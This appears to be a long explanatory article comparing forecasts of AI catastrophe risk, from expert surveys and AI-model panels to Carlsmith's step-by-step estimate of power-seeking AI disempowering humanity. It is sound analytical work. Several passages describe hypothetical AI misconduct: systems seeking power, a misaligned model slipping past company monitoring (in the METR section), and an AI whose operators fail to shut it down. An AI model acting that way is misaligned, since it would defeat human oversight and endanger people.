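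They illustrate a fairly informative question with a worried person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, the person's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. (The weighted average is still 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.)

### The 2026 expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks a standing group of experts for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the group's size at 339, including people from industry and academia. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

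The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and the median forecasts are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

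The panel's overall medians imply a risk of roughly 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.06% a year after that. The annual risk changes surprisingly little if the danger is supposed to peak when machines overtake people. But the medians for different dates may come from different panelists, so perhaps no single expert expects the risk to be this steady.

These results conflict with Anthropic researcher Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, because the LEAP median for the death of a tenth of humanity, a broader event, is only 2% by 2050. The results don't show whether experts have become more or less worried since the 2022 tournament, because the tournament's 3% was for extinction and LEAP's 5% is for the broader event.

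### A million deaths or $100 billion

Another expert study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), reported far higher numbers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds and rated the AI risks they knew most about. They gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody introduced new safety measures. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

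The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for 2030, but the Delphi study counted much smaller events as catastrophes. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as lasting authoritarian rule. LEAP's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 million people.

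LEAP's results show how much the threshold matters. The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% by 2050, compared with 2% for a global catastrophe. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians (0.62 × 0.25) gives a rough estimate of about 16% by 2031. The lower threshold therefore raises the LEAP figure about fiftyfold, from 0.3% to 16%, which accounts for most of its difference from the Delphi study's highest figure.

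The definitions don't match exactly, since the threshold is 50 deaths in one and a million in the other. But both studies also count a loss of $100 billion, which is probably the easiest part of either definition to meet. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. LEAP's experts give a one in four chance that this figure will be $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly.

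One Delphi panelist called the question "severely flawed" for a similar reason, as PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports. The panelist wrote that if 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the damage exceeds $1 million. By the same arithmetic, the loss reaches $100 billion when two million people lose a year's work at that salary. That would be a serious economic problem, but few people mean this when they talk about p(doom).

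The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise well above the median. But 21.5% is the figure for only one of 24 risks. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each, the other six had a 5% chance each, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 89%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way because the risks overlap and are probably correlated. They didn't ask for a total, so the panel's overall estimate is unknown, but the threshold explains most of the gap for any one risk.

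The experts thought ordinary, cost-effective safety measures would lower the risk from dangerous capabilities to about 12% and the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals people did not intend) to 9%. Even with these measures, their estimates for five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, stayed above 10%.

### Panels made of AI models

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) poses questions like LEAP's to AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced it on 11 September 2026. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

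The headline forecast is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. The median chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity and has AI as its immediate cause was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A median of 6% means the other two were both between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5's forecast was well below the other three. AIRO updates its forecasts weekly, which may be why Harford gives a figure below 5% for 2050.

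In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. Selecting the models by a rule and taking the median of their four numbers are mechanical steps, but each number is still a holistic judgment.

A formula also gives the same answer every time, which AI models often don't. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 researchers' question five times at each reasoning setting. Differences between models and settings explained about 54% of the variation in single answers, and the rest came from the same model giving different answers on repeated tries. Averaging the five answers raised the share explained by models and settings to 85%.

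The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they were trained on much of the same text, probably including published polls. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts, and Kauk doubts that the estimates are independent judgments.

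More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. If price reflects ability, more capable models estimate a higher risk, but Kauk cautions that price is an imperfect measure of it. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate.

AIRO's models, unlike Kauk's, have web access and can easily find LEAP's results, so AIRO is not an independent check on the human experts. But AIRO's probability for 2050 was still three times LEAP's, which means the models weren't simply copying the LEAP median.

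### Conditional estimates for epidemics

Researchers have asked how the risk of one kind of disaster, a human-caused epidemic, depends on what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000, whether by accident or on purpose and with or without AI.

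The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

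Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered. An expert who still accepted their estimate of the risk if AI matched the virologists should then have raised their overall estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

Conditional estimates have an advantage over a single p(doom) because the expert commits beforehand to how new evidence would change the answer. They also show what the overall estimate assumed. Someone who says 1.5% if AI matches the virologists and 0.3% overall can't have given the condition more than a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. However, the 1.5% is still an untested judgment.

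### The estimates side by side

The figures are medians except for the Delphi study's, which are means.

| Exercise | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, June–October 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, April–May 2023 | 11 worried experts; 11 sceptics | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse, beginning by 2100 | 20%; 0.12% (after debate) |
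| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, split between wordings | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, usually with no deadline | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Biorisk study, 2025 | 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 in 2028 | 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm by 2030, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 risks; highest 21.5% |
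| LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | Panel experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 0.3% by 2030; 2% by 2050; 5% by 2100 |
| LEAP, slow progress | Same | Same | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| LEAP, rapid progress | Same | Same | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| LEAP, smaller event | Same | AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Four AI models | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030; 6% by 2050; 12.3% by 2100 |
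| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 AI models | Same as the AI Impacts survey, with no deadline | 10% |

### What medians hide

The median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Someone who considers every researcher equally likely to be right has good reason to use the mean, because it reflects how worried the most worried researchers are. But the mean is sensitive to careless or extreme answers. If one person in a hundred switches from 5% to 99%, the mean rises by almost a percentage point and the median stays the same.

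The median can also make opinion look steadier than it is, because so many people choose round numbers. AI Impacts checked how the median would change if the least worried people had dropped out or skipped the question. In the worst case, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%. So many people answered exactly 5% that opinion could shift a good deal before the median moved, and the median might then jump straight to 10%.

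*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was therefore at least 10% for the wording with the highest share, but below 10% for the wording with the lowest.

### How wording changes the answers

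AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question. The first group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the second estimated the chance of this happening "within the next 100 years". The median was 5% in both groups. The third group estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and its median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the third estimate should not be higher than the first. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

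The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed the public. It showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A change that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. The survey changed both the format and the examples, and people who commented on the institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered.

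AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made this kind of mistake. A researcher who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave answers similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who hadn't. These are good reasons to doubt that 5% means one in a million, but they don't rule out a smaller overstatement. If the answers were ten times too high, correcting them would turn 5% into 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

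Organisations can also make mistakes when they report the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented forecasts of how panelists would vote as if they were ordinary probabilities. Someone who expects a borderline outcome might predict that the panel will split evenly without giving either side's description a 50% chance of being true. The institute corrected the report after readers objected. It also wrote in its announcement of AIRO that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction, although his 25% was for things going "really, really badly".

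A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open-ended question, what worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers did not suggest they were preoccupied with existential risk. This is consistent with the 5% median, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

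### Who declines to answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part in its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

To avoid attracting mainly worried people, AI Impacts mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation and paid respondents, typically $50. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced the result. This comparison doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who know the subject and object to the survey.

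A very small poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone contacted, might have refused because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. Such refusals therefore probably had little effect on the survey's median. The median is less reliable if the many people who were too busy to reply were also less worried.

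The response rate was not unusually low for such a large survey. AI Impacts puts the rate for the University College London survey at 4%. Some groups were less likely to reply than others, but their views differed. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often and gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

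Panels that demand months of work have a more serious problem. A comment on the announcement of the 2022 tournament gives drop-out rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Another comment reports that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore come from who was willing to spend a summer on the tournament, rather than from what the experts know about AI.

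## Estimates of AI risk built from a chain of steps

Most surveys ask people for a single estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, divided the question into six steps. He gave each step a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%.

Carlsmith set out to estimate the probability that, by 2070, AI systems beyond human control will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity. This is broader than extinction, since people might survive it. The systems he considered can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

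Each probability assumes that all the steps above it have happened. In 2023, superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment answered the same questions. The last column shows their median answers.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
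| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe (it drastically reduces how good the future can be) | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith explains each figure briefly. He gave only 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones, partly because he expected testing to expose many problems before deployment. He also gave 40% to disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humans losing control, but he thought humanity would be in serious trouble if it had let things go that far.

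The multiplication is mechanical, but all six inputs are holistic judgments. Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and says he gives them mainly to make disagreement more productive. The superforecasters' answers suggest that this works. They gave a 42% chance that the world would reach the point where dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to deploy, about twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave only a 0.5% chance that this would then lead to an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 25%. Comparing only their overall p(doom) figures would have hidden where they disagree. The two sides also disagree about whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe at all, which is partly a question of values that a good forecasting record does little to answer.

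The final estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the probability of each step. Lowering every one of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten points would give 1.6%, while raising them all by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, would give 12.7%, about eight times the lower figure. Few people can tell a 40% chance from a 50% one on questions like these. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

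In May 2022, about a year after releasing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the steps. Raising the first five from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to about 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46% would double the total, but so would raising the chance of disempowerment alone from 40% to 80%. Readers can't tell which of these very different changes is closer to what happened.

### Experiments on splitting a question

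Psychologists have tested whether people estimate better when they break a problem into parts. For example, someone who has no idea how many tennis balls a country buys each year could estimate the number of players, how often they play and how many balls they use each time, then multiply the three numbers.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested the hypothesis that splitting a problem into parts helps only when the answer is an extreme number that people are very unsure about. In a reanalysis of two published studies, splitting improved accuracy on nine problems of this kind but not on six others. In later experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten new problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain values, but it often made estimates worse on other problems.

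Splitting an estimate into parts can make it more or less accurate, depending on the size of the errors. Suppose people's direct guesses at some huge quantity are typically wrong by a factor of 100. If they can estimate three parts of it to within a factor of three each, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about seven (3 to the power √3). But if the direct guess was already within a factor of two, the same split would make the estimate less accurate.

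It isn't clear which kind of problem AI catastrophe is. The risk is uncertain. If the true figure is one in a million, it is also extreme, and splitting the question should help. At 10% it isn't extreme, and a direct guess might do as well. MacGregor and Armstrong's participants were also estimating quantities that somebody could look up, not the probability of a single event.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

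Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, advises people never to estimate probabilities this way. In a 2016 post, he called it the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, which multiplies to 1.6%, and put the overall chance at 2%.

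By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of the hurdles. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry written after Trump won the nomination, accepts that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable. It faults Silver only for not seeing that a Trump who had cleared four hurdles would be a strong favourite to clear the rest. Using the market's 74% for the last two hurdles would have raised the original forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%, so this mistake lowered the forecast by a factor of about three, and Trump's nomination would still have been a surprise without it.

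Yudkowsky thinks the most important mistake is failing to update on the earlier steps. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that disaster requires three steps. Each step has a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. On its own, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance of disaster is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. To get this answer by multiplying, a forecaster would have to give the steps chances of 50%, 82% and 89%, because each step that happens is evidence that control is hard.

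People also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. If six steps each have a 90% chance, the product is 53%. Someone who cautiously says 80% for each step gets 26%, and someone who says 70% gets 12%. A sceptic can push the answer down further by listing more steps. A chain also leaves out any route to disaster that skips one of its steps. Carlsmith accepts this point and treats his 5% as a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for AI that seeks power in ways that don't fit all six steps, and he leaves out disasters in which people use AI to do harm.

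Nate Soares, another researcher who thinks disaster is likely, raised similar objections to Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks this figure is much too low. He argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If humanity has to succeed at six tasks and has a 90% chance at each, its chance of survival is only 53%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly argues that Carlsmith should describe the goal as reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than as avoiding a catastrophe.

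Soares's version can mislead in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Someone who lists six independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance gets a 47% chance of disaster. If the right figure for each was 2%, the total should have been 11%. A person who doesn't like giving very low probabilities will make disaster look likely when they list routes to it and unlikely when they list the steps towards it.

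Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the method, pointing out that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that it is "really hard" to imagine, and fully believe, that several surprising things have already happened. He also admits that his first attempt had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

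Kaufman's better argument is that two examples don't show whether a method usually helps. Businesses routinely estimate what share of website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall share directly. That is fair, but a business can count how many visitors reach each stage. He asked readers for more examples, and one commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project split questions up all the time. This is an anecdote, but it comes from a project where forecasters learned how accurate they were.

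Carlsmith replies that a direct guess can hide how many things have to happen. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he says he doesn't think giving up on separate steps would solve the problem. A commenter in the same discussion objected that a 5% estimate meant being 95% confident of no disaster, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence".

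Carlsmith tried to check for such effects by rewriting the argument. In a three-step version, he gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also restated the six steps as ways to avoid catastrophe and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. But he had deliberately kept his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement between the versions is weak evidence against such effects.

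A better check is to ask the same people for both the steps and the total. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, did this in a survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The 42 respondents, from online communities interested in AI risk, estimated the chance that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Their average direct estimate was 23.2%, while their average answers to the steps multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had a much larger gap. Their median for all six steps happening was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. (Some of that gap may come from multiplying medians that belong to different people.)

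So people tend to give lower estimates when they work in steps, as Yudkowsky predicted, but the surveys can't show whether the lower or the higher estimate is closer to the truth. The effect is also small compared with the disagreement about the steps. Soares got his own estimate of about 77% by multiplying the probabilities he gave to three steps, which were 85%, 95% and 95%.

### Bates's 1.6% and the choice of average

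Bates's best-known figure is much lower than either average in the survey. It is 1.6%, and it comes from the same 42 people.

Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans have seen no sign of aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step in the chain, then multiplied these answers to get one possible value for the risk. It repeated this process to produce 5,000 values. One very low answer makes the product tiny, and high answers can't offset it because no probability can exceed 100%. More than half of the simulated risks were therefore below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

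The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, and the arithmetic mean of the same simulated risks is about 9.6%. To see how far averages can differ, suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is fairly easy to control, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is hard to control, with a 60% risk.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | The middle value | 1% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 0.01^0.9 × 0.6^0.1 | 1.5% |
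| Geometric mean of the odds | (1/99)^0.9 × (60/40)^0.1 = 0.0167, turned back into a probability | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% | 6.9% |

If 1,000 planets were in this situation, AI would be easy to control on 900 of them, and nine of those would have a catastrophe. It would be hard to control on the other 100, and 60 of those would have one. That makes 69 catastrophes on 1,000 planets, or 6.9%. A government that must decide now how much to spend on prevention needs this number. An insurer that based its premiums on 1.6% would collect too little to cover its claims.

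The median is still useful for describing the most likely situation, and the geometric mean of odds has a good record for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. But averaging opinions about an event is a different task from averaging over situations that might be real. Bates thinks either mean is defensible and cares more about the whole range. The range does matter when research could show which of the two situations in the table is real. A government could then avoid expensive precautions nine times out of ten, so it might be better off doing the research first.

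The way Bates mixed the answers is a more serious problem because it assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others. If one person gives 90% to each of three steps and another gives 10% to each, their overall estimates are 72.9% and 0.1%, with a mean of 36.5%. Picking the answer to each step at random from either person lowers the mean to 12.5%. This is the same error as forgetting to update on earlier steps. In Bates's survey, keeping each respondent's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to about 2.3%.

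Open Philanthropy gave the essay a $25,000 third prize, although Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* cautions that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion. Bates was right that a single figure hides a lot of uncertainty. But the range of simulated risks mostly reflects disagreement among 42 people, which doesn't make a low-risk world more likely.

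### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

More recent models cover narrower harms, for which there is data on at least some of the steps. Murray and colleagues published the most detailed one in December 2025, mainly for cyberattacks. They define risk as the product of how often somebody starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to the end, and the harm that results.

They first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. No one can model every combination, so they pick a set meant to represent the rest. They then divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how many attacks each makes in a year, the chance that every tactic in the attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. Next they estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI.

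To work out what AI adds, they choose indicators that people can measure, such as an AI model's score on a test of hacking skills. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given score would change each factor. These invented figures show how the calculation works for an attack that needs three tactics:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 15 |
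| Chance that an attack succeeds | 50% × 40% × 10% = 2% | 60% × 50% × 20% = 6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $90 million |

Together, the modest-looking changes in the table more than quadruple the damage. In the model, a defence would do most good against the hardest tactic, where going back from 20% to 10% would halve the damage.

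Murray and colleagues use a version of the Delphi method in which experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, instead of single figures like these. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats the process many times. The results support statements such as "there is a 10% chance that damage will exceed $1 billion a year". Because few people know both AI and cybercrime well, the researchers have also tried using AI models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts.

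The test scores in such a model are measurements, and records of past attacks provide some evidence about how often criminals attack and how much damage they do. But experts have to judge how far a higher test score helps a real criminal, and the estimate of AI's contribution depends on that. Murray and colleagues say that there is little data on harm caused by AI, which makes it hard to check their models. (Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks limits how high the risk can have been.)

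Cyber models do have one big advantage over Carlsmith's chain. If a model predicts that AI will increase annual damage tenfold and the next year's figures show no change, researchers can look for the mistake. Murray and colleagues want to apply the method to loss of control over AI too. Cybercriminals attack every day, but nobody has a record of how often an AI system starts to take power from humanity, so experts would have to judge all the main factors.

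Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it is. They held a workshop with 22 experts and compared the scenario method with one that uses Bayesian networks.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. It can include a hidden cause that affects several steps, such as the difficulty of controlling AI, which avoids the error of treating those steps as independent. Analysts can also use it to update every estimate when new evidence arrives. But it needs far more numbers than a chain of steps. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues say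 that getting well-calibrated numbers from experts is already difficult.

They also see a problem with copying engineers' methods for reactors and rockets. Engineers can list most of the ways a machine might fail, but nobody has a complete list for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings. The workshop left open how to cover the whole range of risks, how detailed models should be, how to check them, and who should build and oversee them. Jackson and colleagues think progress will require independent evaluators and institutions that keep the models up to date, as well as better mathematics.

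### Trees that show which questions to ask

Forecasters can also use steps to find out what would change their minds. In a conditional tree, they start with the catastrophe and look for an earlier event that would most help them predict it. Then they ask what they would most want to know next if that event happened, and if it didn't.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that by 2030 an AI system will cause $1 billion of damage while its operators try and fail to shut it down. If that happened, her estimate would rise to 20%, and if it didn't, it would fall to 3.3%. On the branch where the event happens, she might next ask whether governments respond with strict licensing. If she gives that a 50% chance, her estimates could be 10% with licensing and 30% without it.

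Unlike Carlsmith's chain, the tree has some risk on every branch, so it doesn't assume a single route to disaster. People will also live to see the answers to its early questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has built trees of this kind from interviews with AI experts. Forecasters can score the expert's 10% in 2030, but not the 20% or the 3.3%, which are judgments about 2100. Good questions may also be scarce. In their eight-week debate, the worried experts and sceptics found that one of their best questions would have narrowed the gap between them by only about one percentage point.

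### Risk reports without a calculation

AI companies still describe the most serious risks mainly in words. Anthropic's risk report judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July 2026. METR reviewed that judgment in October 2026, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

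METR's reasoning contains an informal chain in which a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, the ability to act on them and a way past the company's monitoring. With invented probabilities of 30%, 1% and 50%, the risk would be 0.15%. If a more capable model raised the probability of the second step to 50%, the risk would be 7.5%, even if the other two probabilities stayed the same. Writing down numbers like these would show how quickly a judgment of "low" risk could become outdated.

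The numbers would still be judgments, and their quality would depend on what evidence the people making them had seen. METR saw non-public examples that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone working only from the public evidence would probably have overestimated the monitoring, however carefully they multiplied the probabilities of the steps.

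## Whether a catastrophe probability can be tested or used

A government has to decide how far to rely on an estimate of AI risk, whether it comes from a survey, a debate or a chain of steps. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that governments should not rely on such estimates at all. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or showing a record of accurate forecasts. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

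### Past cases, theory and track records

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records they choose, but that is accurate enough to set premiums. For AI, forecasters have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

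Even thousands of relevant cases may not help us estimate the risk of extinction if they are all much smaller in scale. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of terrorism. Researchers compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks from a 50-year period and found that the larger the attack, the rarer it was, in a regular pattern. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern held over three orders of magnitude in attack size, and the calculation extends it over seven more. If the frequency of larger attacks fell very slightly faster than the pattern predicts, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

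The risk of an asteroid catastrophe is easier to estimate because physics lets researchers reason from smaller events to larger ones. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption doesn't help them estimate whether people could control the AI.

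The remaining possible reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. The record would be no reason to believe this, because predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing.

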